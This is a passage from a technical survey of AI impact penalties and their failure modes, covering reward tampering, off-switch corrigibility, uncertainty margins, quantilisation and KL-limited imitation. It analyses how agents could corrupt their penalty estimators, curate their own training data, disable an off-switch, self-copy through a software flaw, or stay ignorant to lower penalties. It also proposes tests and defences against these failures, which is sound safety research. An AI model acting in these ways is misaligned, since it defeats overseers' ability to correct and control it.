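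An agent that learns without planning needs a different test, because its code contains no explicit score for the future. In model-free AUP, the agent learns from a reward that already includes the penalty, which it computes from its current auxiliary Q-values. If an action corrupts those values, later penalties are smaller, and the agent may learn to repeat the action. The effect may be weak in training with short episodes, since the agent credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. It could matter more for an agent that runs continuously.

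To measure tampering, the evaluator can train the agent with two extra actions that have the same immediate reward, one that corrupts the penalty estimator and one that does nothing. If the agent chooses the corrupting action more often, that would be evidence that it has learned to tamper. The evaluator should allow plenty of exploration, because an agent that has never tried the corrupting action cannot have learned that it increases its reward.

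### Checking access to the model and its training data

The designer should also list every way the agent could change the estimator, such as writing to the files that store the model, altering memory or sensor logs, or labeling its own training examples. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) concludes that preventing this kind of tampering requires systems whose agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. The same applies to an impact penalty. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will keep working as agents become more capable, which is a reason to remove the agent's incentive to tamper as well as its access.

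Removing write access is not enough if the agent chooses what the model learns from, as in the earlier example of the robot that collects footage of rubber vases.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested a method that uses the agent's current values to screen its training data. When the reward for a new step of experience differs enough from what the agent's reward model predicts, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that step and one without. It then scores both resulting policies using a frozen version of the agent's current reward and value estimates, and discards the new step if including it lowers the score.

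Opryshko and colleagues tried this in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks with loopholes in the reward. For example, in a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, the agent could flip a switch that changed the reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Ordinary learning agents exploited the loopholes, while the screened agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needed initial data without any exploits. In one world, where a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato, they also supplied an accurate model of the environment for the scoring. A designer of an impact penalty may not have such data or such a model.

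The experiments concerned rewards, but the vase example shows how the method might work for a penalty. After learning from the rubber-vase footage, the robot would break the real vase. By the present estimates, that scores −5, while the robot trained without the footage scores 0, so the method would discard the footage.

The same rule can also reject a correction. Suppose the present model wrongly predicts that the vase will survive, and new footage shows that it is fragile. A robot trained on the footage would decline the task and get 0, while one trained without it would do the task for a predicted score of 5, so the method would discard the footage. This is consistent with the guarantee that Opryshko and colleagues prove, which is that if the estimates can be wrong by up to ε, the method may reject data that would improve true performance by up to 2ε. Here the estimate is 5 and the true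 value is −5, so ε is 10, and the guarantee doesn't cover an improvement of only 5.

Hibbard argues that an agent must instead judge a new prediction model by how well it explains past experience, since it cannot judge a better model by using its existing one to look forward. An update based on the footage of the fragile vase would pass this test, but one based on the footage of rubber vases might pass too, since that footage also shows things that really happened. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a utility function based on a learned model depends on the agent's entire history, because the model does. An agent that chooses its experiences therefore has some influence over its future penalty.

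The evaluator can train one version of the impact estimator on all the data and another only on data the agent did not choose, then compare their predictions on a fixed set of cases with known outcomes. If including the data the agent chose lowers the predicted impact of harmful actions, the evaluator should find out why before using that data.

### Checking what task training changes

An impact estimator can also become too low without any action by the agent. This can happen if the designer trains the whole system to maximise penalised reward, and the training algorithm is free to adjust the estimator along with the policy. Let p be the predicted probability that the vase breaks. The predicted score for doing the task is:

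5 − 10p

Reducing p by 0.1 raises this score by 1, even if the real vase is no safer. Suppose p starts at its correct value of 1, and each training step on the task lowers it by 0.1. After five steps the predicted score is 0, and after six it is 1, so the robot prefers to break the vase. Claims 8 and 9 do not rule this out, because they concern what the agent gains through its actions, and here the training algorithm changes the estimator directly.

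To keep the agent from gaining by altering its own model, the designer can stop the task objective from updating the estimator, as Turner and colleagues did in SafeLife by freezing the Q-network. Naiff and Goel suggest teaching a system about impact in a final stage of training that leaves its world model unchanged, for instance by training a separate classifier.

Freezing only the last part of a network may not be enough, because if the policy and the estimator share earlier layers, task training can change the frozen part's input and therefore its predictions. The designer should record the estimator's predictions for a fixed set of states and actions before task training and compare them with its predictions afterwards. The set should include harmful actions that the task gives the agent a reason to take, since the task objective would push those predictions down.

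## Checking whether the agent gains from ignorance or unpredictability

An agent that doesn't tamper with its model can still get a low penalty if the model can't predict the damage. A designer can't fix this by making the penalty cover every effect, because almost any act can have vast consequences that nobody can predict, as in Naiff and Goel's lifted-finger example.

### Why penalties leave out unpredictable effects

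In 2019, Turner started a forum discussion, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, to collect doubts about impact penalties. Krakovna replied with a ranked list of concerns and put butterfly effects of this kind second. Taken literally, these effects mean that no action has a low impact. A penalty that counted all of them would be high for careful and reckless plans alike, so the agent would have to give up a lot of useful work to be safe.

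Krakovna observed that people avoid this problem by counting only effects that are easy to predict. They hold someone responsible for being hit by a car after walking into a busy street, but not for being hit by a brick that falls from a building.

Krakovna objects that a penalty with the same exemption might give an agent a reason to cause butterfly effects deliberately. People can't do this, but a more capable system might be able to channel its impact through them. *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* (Filan, 2019) collects situations for checking how a penalty behaves, and one of them, "Chaotic Hurricanes", illustrates this danger. Filan thought it likely that he had misjudged the right answer to at least one case, or that at least one was incoherent.

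Krakovna was more hopeful about penalties that measure abilities. In a chaotic world, even doing nothing is irreversible, so an agent can't preserve the ability to return to an exact state, but it can still preserve the ability to achieve a goal. For example, breaking a vase makes it harder to achieve a goal that requires intact vases, however the air molecules move afterwards. She expected chaos to cause little trouble if designers could find auxiliary goals that mostly depend on things people care about. Her greatest concern included how to find such goals, because she expected randomly chosen ones to depend mostly on irrelevant details.

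### Can an agent exploit what it cannot predict?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that if chaos makes something unpredictable for people, such as the weather more than about ten days ahead, even an arbitrarily intelligent AI could not predict it. This limits deliberate steering, since an agent can't choose a plan for the sake of an effect it can't connect with that plan. But many things are hard for people to predict without being inherently unpredictable, and AI Impacts accepts that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. In computer simulations, small, well-timed changes to the atmosphere have altered a hurricane's track several days later.

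The danger therefore depends on whether the agent can predict an effect well enough to use it while the penalty treats it as noise. Suppose an agent earns reward for filling a reservoir and controls a fleet of cloud-seeding aircraft. One set of flight paths raises the chance of a storm over the reservoir five days later from 10% to 60%, and the chance of a flood in a nearby town from 10% to 40%. A detailed weather model predicts both changes, while a coarse model predicts neither.

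| Model used for planning | Model used for the penalty | Predicted rise in the chance of a useful storm | Predicted rise in flood risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Detailed | 50 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
| Detailed | Coarse | 50 percentage points | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 0 | 0 |

If the agent plans with a detailed model but its penalty is computed from a coarse one, it has a reason to cause the storm and is not penalized for the flood. If both models are coarse, it might still cause a flood by accident, but it has no reason to prefer these flight paths.

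An agent that learns by trial and error can exploit the same mismatch without a detailed model. It may learn from its rewards that certain flight paths lead to high reward, while its penalty model still treats the weather as random. A designer should therefore check whether the agent can predict or learn about reward using any information that the penalty estimator lacks.

### Restricting what the agent can model

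The easiest solution Krakovna saw was to restrict the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, which she said would obviously make the agent less useful. In the reservoir example, the designer would give the agent only the coarse model. The agent then couldn't plan around a storm five days away, even when doing so was harmless, or foresee a flood that it should avoid.

Restricting what the agent perceives involves a similar trade-off. An agent that can't detect individual air molecules will treat all their arrangements as the same, which keeps irrelevant details out of the penalty. But an agent with human-level perception might also miss important things that people find hard to detect. Krakovna's example is poisonous gas in a room.

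An alternative is to inspect the agent's internal workings for signs that it is deliberately optimising something it should leave alone, such as who will be alive in the distant future. The agent could then keep its detailed model. But an inspector would have to know what makes part of the agent's processing refer to a particular group of people and what counts as optimising for them, and both problems are unsolved.

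### Measuring power against "dumber" beliefs

The choice of beliefs also matters for penalties on power, the ability to achieve many different goals. One natural penalty applies when an action changes the agent's beliefs about how much it can achieve, but this penalty is zero for an agent that predicts perfectly.

Suppose an agent in a deterministic world plans to disable its off-switch tomorrow and then run for ten days. It expects to run for those ten days both before and after disabling the switch, so its belief doesn't change and the penalty is zero. In a world with chance events, its estimate of its power may rise or fall, but the average of its possible future estimates equals its present one, so it never expects to gain power. People would say that the agent gained power by disabling the switch, but the agent already counted that power as its own.

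The AUP penalty in the earlier off-switch example is tiny for a related reason. The agent expects to disable the switch a step later anyway.

One way around this is to measure the agent's power using "dumber" beliefs than its own. Suppose that in a simpler model, staff switch the agent off after three days unless something prevents them. Disabling the switch then raises the expected running time from three days to ten, so the penalty counts a gain of seven days. AUP's inaction rollouts are similar because they are computed as if the agent will do nothing, even if it plans to act.

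The drawback is that the penalty doesn't reflect anything the agent knows that is missing from the simpler model. If the agent has found a software flaw that lets it copy itself to another computer, the simpler model may still predict three days of running time after the copy is made. The penalty is then zero, although the agent understands what it has gained. As in the reservoir example, the agent plans with knowledge that isn't used to compute the penalty.

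Proxies for power, such as how much money the agent has, have a similar weakness because the agent can gain power in ways they don't measure. Future research could define power in a world with several agents, where no agent can model everything perfectly and even a very capable one could be surprised by how much it can achieve.

### When it pays not to look

An agent may also be able to lower its penalty by avoiding information. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for pushing a cloth-covered tray off a shelf. There is a 10% chance that the cloth hides a vase, which would break. The penalty weight is 5, and looking under the cloth does not itself affect the score. The table shows the robot's expected score under two penalties. One counts the expected number of broken vases, while the other ignores any outcome with a probability below 20%.

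| Penalty | Push without looking | Look, then push only if there is no vase |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| Ignores outcomes below 20% | 1 | 0.9 |

With the expected-damage penalty, looking raises the robot's best expected score by 0.4. Free information can't lower that score under this kind of penalty, because the agent can always ignore it. With the 20% threshold, looking lowers the score by 0.1, because the robot might find a vase that it would then have to count. The threshold therefore rewards the robot for remaining ignorant, even though it is an obvious way to exclude unpredictable effects.

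An evaluator can test whether an agent gains from ignorance by offering it two routes that are identical except that one reveals an object hidden under a cloth. The object should matter only to the penalty, so that the agent has no other reason to prefer either route. If the agent consistently takes the route that keeps the object hidden, it probably gains from not knowing what the object is.

Penalizing expected damage removes the reward for ignorance only if the model's probabilities are reasonable. If the model assigns zero probability to anything being under the cloth, the predicted penalty is zero and looking seems pointless. The agent isn't avoiding information in that case, but it is no less likely to break the vase.

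### Penalising changes in belief

Naiff and Goel asked researchers to restate existing impact penalties for agents that see only part of the world and rely on imperfect models. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to partial observation. A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or shut it down. In Nayebi's basic game, an assistant can act at once and bypass its off-switch, propose an action and wait for a human to approve it, or shut itself off.

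The assistant has a belief b about the present state. After it moves and sees any human reply, it has a new belief b′ about the resulting state. If there are k auxiliary utilities uᵢ, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is:

belief-AUP = (1/k) × Σᵢ |average of uᵢ under b − average of uᵢ under b′|

Unlike the Q-values in ordinary AUP, uᵢ scores the state itself, so the designer has to write any ability worth preserving into uᵢ. One of Nayebi's examples is a utility that equals 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline is also simpler. Nayebi defines inaction as leaving the state unchanged, so the penalty compares the new belief with the old one without predicting what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing.

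Read literally, the formula for the off-switch utility always gives 1, even if the switch is broken. It counts the switch as working if a human "off" reply leads to a state in the shutdown set, but Nayebi defines that set to include every state that follows such a reply, whether or not the assistant has stopped. A designer would need to define the shutdown set as the states in which the assistant has stopped.

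With that correction, and the off-switch as the only auxiliary utility, a few invented cases show how the penalty behaves:

| What happens | Belief that the switch works, before and after | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant knowingly breaks the switch | 0.9 → 0 | 0.9 |
| The assistant breaks the switch unawares | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0 |
| A human reply reveals that the switch was already broken | 0.9 → 0 | 0.9 |
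| The assistant knowingly reverses the switch's condition, repairing it if broken and breaking it if working | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 |

The penalty is right when the assistant knowingly breaks the switch. However, it misses damage the assistant didn't foresee, and it penalizes the assistant for learning about damage it didn't cause. When the assistant reverses the switch's condition, it is certain to either repair or break the switch, but the chances of each cancel in the average.

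The penalty for news gives the assistant a reason to avoid information. Suppose the human always cancels the plan if the switch is broken and always approves it otherwise. The belief has a 90% chance of rising from 0.9 to 1, a change of 0.1, and a 10% chance of falling to 0, a change of 0.9. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, although the reply doesn't alter the switch. An uninformative reply would incur no penalty.

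Nayebi's assistant can influence the human's reply because it sends a message along with its proposal. The message has to be truthful, but Nayebi notes that it can still leave out crucial information. Since avoiding impact takes priority over the task, the assistant may prefer a message that makes the reply less informative.

### What happens over several rounds

Nayebi's multi-step version applies the penalty in each round. On the natural reading of the definitions, the assistant observes the world at the start of a round, forms b, then acts and forms b′. It makes its observations before forming b, so the penalty doesn't count what it learns from them.

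But the penalty can also miss damage that the assistant discovers between two comparisons. Suppose the assistant breaks the switch in round one without noticing. Its belief stays at 0.9, so the penalty is zero. At the start of round two, its camera shows the broken switch, and b falls to 0. If its next action leaves the switch broken, b′ is also 0, and the penalty is again zero. The assistant was not penalized for the damage in either round, even though it now knows that the switch is broken.

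Using the same evidence for both sides of the comparison is better than adding the new observation only to b′, which would also penalize the assistant for innocent discoveries. The assistant would consider each possible earlier state, predict what its action turned that state into, and average the size of the change. It would then receive no penalty for learning about an old fault and the full penalty for reversing the switch's condition.

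Even so, the result depends on which outcomes the model allows. If the model gives the action no chance of breaking the switch, the assistant will conclude that the switch was already broken, and the penalty will be zero. If the model gives the action a 5% chance of breaking a working switch, the probability that the action was responsible, and therefore the penalty, is 0.045 / (0.1 + 0.045), or about 0.31.

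### What the guarantee for learned utilities assumes

Nayebi's full design has five utilities. In order of priority, they reward the assistant for waiting for approval, preserving access to the off-switch, being truthful, avoiding impact (belief-AUP) and doing its task. Their weights run from α₁ for waiting to α₅ for the task, and Nayebi sets gaps between them to stop a gain on the task from outweighing a safety violation.

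The gap for impact depends on the smallest non-zero penalty. If task utility lies between −1 and 1 and that penalty is 0.01, the weight on impact must be more than 200 times the weight on the task. As with λ, no weight is large enough if the predicted penalty is zero.

Nayebi first proves that an assistant with the exact utilities behaves as intended in a single round. The theorem for learned utilities has two conditions:

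- For every possible history of the game, the learned total utility differs from the true one by at most ε_model.
- The assistant's expected true utility is within ε_ctrl of the best achievable.

A failure means that the assistant doesn't wait for approval, lies or incurs an impact penalty. The theorem states:

probability of failure ≤ C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins, which come from the gaps between the weights. If each margin is 10, C is 0.3. If the planner is perfect and the largest error is 0.05, the probability of failure is at most 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%.

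The condition on the planner concerns true utility, but a designer can usually check only how well the assistant maximises the utility it has learned. A bound on the largest error in the learned utility connects the two. Suppose this error is at most ε_model and the assistant's plan falls short of the best learned score by δ. The learned utility may overrate the chosen plan by up to ε_model and underrate the truly best plan by the same amount, so the shortfall in true utility is at most δ + 2ε_model.

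A learned utility with a small average error can still score a harmful history above the best safe plan. Suppose there are 10,000 possible histories and the learned utility is exactly right for all but one. The best safe plan scores 10. In the remaining history, the assistant gains 1 extra point on its task but causes damage with a penalty of 0.9. If the weight on impact is 10, the true score is 10 + 1 − 9 = 2. The learned utility omits the penalty and gives 11.

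| Measure of error over the 10,000 histories | Value |
|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 0.0009 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0081 |
| Largest error | 9 |

An assistant that searches thoroughly will choose the damaging plan because that plan has the highest learned score. The assistant plans perfectly by its learned utility but loses 8 points of true utility. Search selects for such errors for the same reason that it widens the prediction gap. The abstract of Nayebi's paper describes the guarantee in terms of mean squared error, but the theorems assume a limit on the largest error.

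Whether the theorem can cover a faulty world model also depends on how the true utility is defined. If the true impact penalty uses the beliefs of an ideal reasoner with a correct model, the assistant's faulty model adds to ε_model, and the theorem can cover it. If the penalty uses the assistant's own beliefs, breaking the switch unknowingly counts as zero impact, so the assistant could satisfy the theorem perfectly and still do the damage.

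### The theorem for several rounds

The multi-step theorem also limits the largest error, this time across every round and history. It adds a condition to ensure that a violation doesn't pay off later. Each safety margin must be greater than:

ε₀ = 2 × B_max × γ / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now. B_max is the largest possible size of the combined utility in one round.

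Nayebi acknowledges that larger weights can meet this condition only if γ is small, and gives a limit of 1/3 in the most favourable case. The true limit is lower. The margin for impact is less than α₄, the weight on impact. The three higher-priority weights are all larger than α₄, so B_max is more than 4α₄ and ε₀ is more than 8α₄γ / (1 − γ). The margin can exceed ε₀ only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a γ barely plans ahead, because it values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now.

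For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which means capping them at a fixed maximum size. Clipping the rewards in every round to the same range doesn't solve the problem, because it limits the benefit of behaving safely now as well as the possible later rewards.

The bound on the probability of failure also grows with the number of rounds, because it includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, which has one term per round. With γ = 0.1, this factor is 11,111 after five rounds, so even tiny errors can make the bound exceed 1 and become meaningless. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about an agent that plans over long periods, though it does not show that such an agent will fail.

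### Data coverage and evaluation quality

Nayebi argues that once the utilities are separated, what remains is the standard machine-learning problem of learning each one accurately. On this view, the remaining risk of reward hacking comes from limited data coverage and poor evaluation, rather than from hidden conflicts between the agent's incentives. Nayebi suggests estimating impact in a language model by measuring distances between the model's internal representations. Nayebi says this works for chats of about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but that agents working for hours with tools will need richer data. The paper reports no experiments with the complete design.

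Separate utilities make the problem easier to examine, since an evaluator can test the impact estimate on its own. But adequate coverage in the test data is harder to achieve than in ordinary prediction, because the agent's choices determine which errors matter. If no history is more than K times as likely under the agent as in the test data, the estimate's mean squared error on the agent's histories is at most K times its mean squared error on the test data. In the example with 10,000 equally likely histories, the agent always picks the one with the error, so K is 10,000. The limit is then 10,000 × 0.0081 = 81, the square of the largest error, so the low test error doesn't rule out a large error on the plan the agent will choose.

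## Making the penalty cautious and limiting the search

A designer who can't rule out large errors in the agent's predictions can still limit the harm those errors do. The designer can add a margin for uncertainty to every predicted impact, or restrict how hard the agent searches for a plan with a good score. In both cases the penalty still comes from the agent's own predictions.

### Adding a margin for uncertainty

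An *ensemble* is a group of models trained to predict the same thing from different random starting points or different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar for situations that are common in the data and to differ for unfamiliar ones, so designers use the size of the difference as a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose three models predict that a plan will have an impact of 2, 3 and 7. The mean is 4, and the cautious value is the highest prediction, 7. If the plan earns a reward of 3 and λ is 0.5, its score with the mean is 3 − 2 = 1. With the cautious value, its score is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so an agent that can score 0 by doing nothing would reject the plan. A milder rule, which Wu and colleagues used for costs, adds k standard deviations to the mean, which gives 6.2 here when k = 1.

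An ensemble also weakens the optimizer's curse. The table shows the lowest predicted impact the agent can expect to find if the three models' errors are independent. As in the earlier example, every plan has a real impact of 10 and prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2.

| Plans compared | One model | Mean of three | Highest of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
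| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

If the three models all make the same errors, the ensemble does no better than one model. Shared errors are most likely for kinds of damage that are missing from the training data. If no vase broke in that data, all three models may predict that breaking one has an impact of 0. The mean, the highest prediction and the standard deviation are then all 0, so caution adds nothing to the penalty, however large k is. Training more models on the same data is unlikely to help.

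With AUP, the designer should calculate the whole penalty under each model and take the highest. Taking the lowest Q-value for each action separately can make the penalty too low. Suppose that under one model the Q-value for the flower goal is 10 after the no-op and 5 after the step past the vase, while under another it is 5 after both. The lowest Q-values are 5 and 5, which gives a penalty of 0, but the higher of the two models' penalties is 5.

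### A margin with a proof

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early version of this idea a formal guarantee. Their method, CAP, trains an agent that must keep its expected total cost below a limit while it learns a model of its environment. CAP replaces the cost c of each action with:

cautious cost(s, a) = c(s, a) + γβ × u(s, a)

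Here u is an upper limit on how far the model's probabilities for the next state can be from the true ones, and β reflects how much such an error can change later costs. If this limit holds for every state and action, any policy that meets the cost limit under the cautious cost also meets it in the real environment.

For a world with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues derived a suitable u:

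u(s, a) = √[ |S| / (8n) × ln(4 |S| |A| / δ) ]

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. This margin depends on experience rather than on disagreement between models. As n approaches zero, it grows without limit, so a robot that has never stepped past the vase could not treat that step as harmless.

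The drawback is that it needs a lot of data. With 64 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, u falls to 0.1 only after the agent has tried the same action in the same state about 7,900 times. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can be so large that no policy meets the limit. In practice, they used κ/√n and adjusted κ based on the costs they measured. This version never broke the limit in 100 simulated grid worlds.

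An agent that works from camera images rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it can't rely on such counts. For larger tasks, CAP used uncertainty estimates from ensembles instead, and the proof no longer applied. In a racing game where any skid broke the limit, CAP broke it in about 93 of 200 training episodes.

### Falling back on a safe policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combined an uncertainty margin with a policy already known to be safe, which might come from a simulator or earlier data. Before each action, their method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a cautious prediction of the future cost if the agent takes the action and then hands control to the safe policy. If the total would reach the budget, the safe policy takes over at once.

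For example, suppose the budget is 25, the agent has already incurred a cost of 10, and the model predicts a further cost of 8. With an uncertainty margin of 4, the total is 22, so the agent goes ahead. With a margin of 9, the total is 27, so the safe policy takes over.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof has demanding assumptions:

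- The environment is smooth, with known limits on how sharply its behaviour, rewards and costs can change, and its random noise follows a normal distribution.
- The true environment always lies within the range of models that the agent considers plausible.
- The safe policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. From every state, it also costs no more than the best policy that meets the budget.

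The second assumption fails if every model misses the harm. The guarantee also covers only expected cost, so a single episode can exceed the budget.

In practice, Wendl and colleagues measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions. SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout training on five simulated tasks in which the environment differed from the one used to produce the safe policy. It did the same on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal.

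Two parts of this method, the cost so far and the safe policy, would be harder to supply for an impact penalty. The agent can only estimate its past impact, and doing nothing is not always a safe policy, as the example of the car on the winding road showed.

### An ensemble that was confidently wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, give an example of shared error. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives by a small car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. They compared safety filters meant to take control before the car hit an obstacle. One of these, UNISafe, becomes cautious when the models in an ensemble disagree. In the slippery region, the models made similar wrong predictions. Their disagreement was no higher there than outside the region, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed.

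Another filter, ACoFi, checked whether its safety estimates were consistent with one another. It crashed too, because estimates learned inside a wrong model can be consistent with that model.

Cao and Bansal's own filter uses the errors it observes. At each step, it works as follows:

1. It compares the state the world model predicted with the state it infers from the latest camera image, and records the size of the error.
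2. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the model's next prediction.
3. It searches within that radius for the state with the worst safety estimate.
4. If that estimate is too low, a safety policy takes over.

When the car entered the slippery region, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

The filter sets the radius using *adaptive conformal inference*, which adjusts it so that errors should exceed it in a chosen share of steps. With a target of 20%, the radius starts at the 80th percentile of past errors. From there, with the step size Cao and Bansal used, one error outside the radius moves it to the 84th percentile, and one inside moves it to the 79th. A maximum radius, set from earlier runs, stops the filter from considering states that make no physical sense.

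Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often prediction errors exceed the radius. With their settings for a robot arm, errors exceed it on at most about 32% of steps in a 1,000-step run, with at least 95% probability. The limit applies to prediction errors, so it doesn't guarantee safety, and the errors outside the radius could be the ones that matter. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes.

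The simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With the world model's ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a comparable success rate. After Cao and Bansal introduced a mismatch between the model and its observations, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled before finishing. The new filter had the highest success rate, although it left more episodes unfinished than it had without the mismatch.

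Its main weakness is that it reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong. The car had time to respond because it began to slide before it reached the obstacle. If the first prediction error comes when the vase breaks, a larger margin comes too late. The filter had also learned to recognise danger from examples of failure, including 1,286 failed runs in the arm task.

### Quantilisation

The remaining remedies limit how far the agent's choices can depart from a trusted pattern of behaviour. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such remedy, *quantilisation*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a reference policy, such as a record of what people do in the same situation. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than always taking the action with the highest score.

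Let b(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and π(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. The top fraction has a total probability of q under the reference policy. The quantiliser keeps the same proportions within it and drops everything else, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

π(a) ≤ b(a) / q

For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that:

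expected cost of the quantiliser = Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(a) c(a)

The last sum is the reference policy's expected cost. The derivation doesn't use the score, so the limit holds even if the agent's model misses the cost entirely. With q = 0.01, a harm that the reference policy causes once in a million decisions has a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per decision.

In the earlier example of 10,000 histories, a thorough search always led to the one with the understated penalty. If the reference policy picks all histories equally often, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks that one only 1% of the time.

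*explained simply quantilizers*, a forum discussion, describes Taylor's theorem as showing that no strategy does better than a quantilizer if the designer knows nothing about the true cost except that the reference policy's expected cost is limited. The discussion also suggests a simple approximation: sample N actions from the reference policy and take the best. A given action has at most an N × b(a) chance of being in the sample, so taking the best of 100 gives the same cost limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

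The limit is useful only if the reference policy is safe. If people break the vase on 2% of trips, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could break it every time. The forum post *when to use quantilization* argues that designers may forget some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This suggests using the penalty for common harms, for which there are data, and quantilisation for harms much rarer than q.

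The limit also weakens when the agent makes many decisions. If it quantilises separately at each of T steps, a whole course of action can become (1/q)^T times as likely. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of 1% under the reference policy. The reference policy would then cause the disaster once in ten billion attempts on average. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would cause it every time if it ranked each of these actions highest.

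The agent could instead quantilise once, over complete plans, which keeps the factor at 100 but spreads the selection over every decision in the plan. With ten independent decisions, picking from the top 1% of plans is about as selective as picking from the top 63% at each decision, since 0.63¹⁰ is about 0.01.

### Staying close to a learned imitator

A designer rarely has the exact probabilities of a trusted policy and would usually train a model to imitate it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that staying close to such an imitator may provide little protection. They measure closeness by *KL divergence*, which developers of language models commonly use to limit how far training changes a model's behaviour:

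KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a) / b(a)]

The divergence is large when the agent often does things to which the imitator assigns low probability, and infinite if the agent does something to which the imitator assigns zero probability.

In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator assigns some probability to things the trusted person would never do. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the person following some simple rule from now on, such as pressing the same button at every step. The agent can then follow that rule indefinitely, and its total divergence from the imitator will be at most ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9. As the agent keeps pressing the button, the imitator assigns a higher probability to the next press, so later presses add almost nothing to the total.

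Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an ideal Bayesian imitator that favours simple explanations. After any simple event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while diverging only slightly from the imitator. The size of the divergence depends on how briefly the event and the agent's goal can be described, and on a further term of the same sort, but not on how safe the trusted person is. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and they become rarer extremely slowly.

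Another experiment used the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total divergence limit of 20 for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either. Starting this pattern used much of the allowed divergence, but continuing it added little more. With a limit of 10, the agent did the same less consistently.

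With a limit of 10, the pattern has a probability of roughly one in 22,000 under the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, which suggests that the agent was further from real teachers than from the model imitating them. They caution that the experiment supports parts of the argument rather than the whole theorem, because current systems differ greatly from the ideal imitator.

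The same problem affects quantilisation. If the imitator gives a probability of one in 1,000 to a harm that the trusted person would never cause, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may cause it 10% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
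|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the vase | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Lift the vase | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Knock the vase over | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest values add up to 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If one of the models is correct, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the trusted person would. Any limit measured against this imitator is then at least as strict as one measured against the person.

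Nobody has found a practical way to compute this imitator. An ensemble is the obvious approximation, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe could happen, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

### Constraining the states the agent visits

Even with a perfect copy of the trusted policy, small changes in action can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated system that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its reward put too much weight on saving money, so it learned to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy. Each dose looked normal, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

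Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose limiting how much the agent changes the frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there. They measure the change by the χ² divergence, which is the average, over the agent's visits, of:

(agent's visit frequency / reference policy's visit frequency) − 1

If the agent visits half of the usual states twice as often and never visits the rest, χ² is 1. Let r be the correlation between the score the agent optimises and the true reward, measured while the reference policy is running. With each gain expressed in standard deviations under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

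true gain ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

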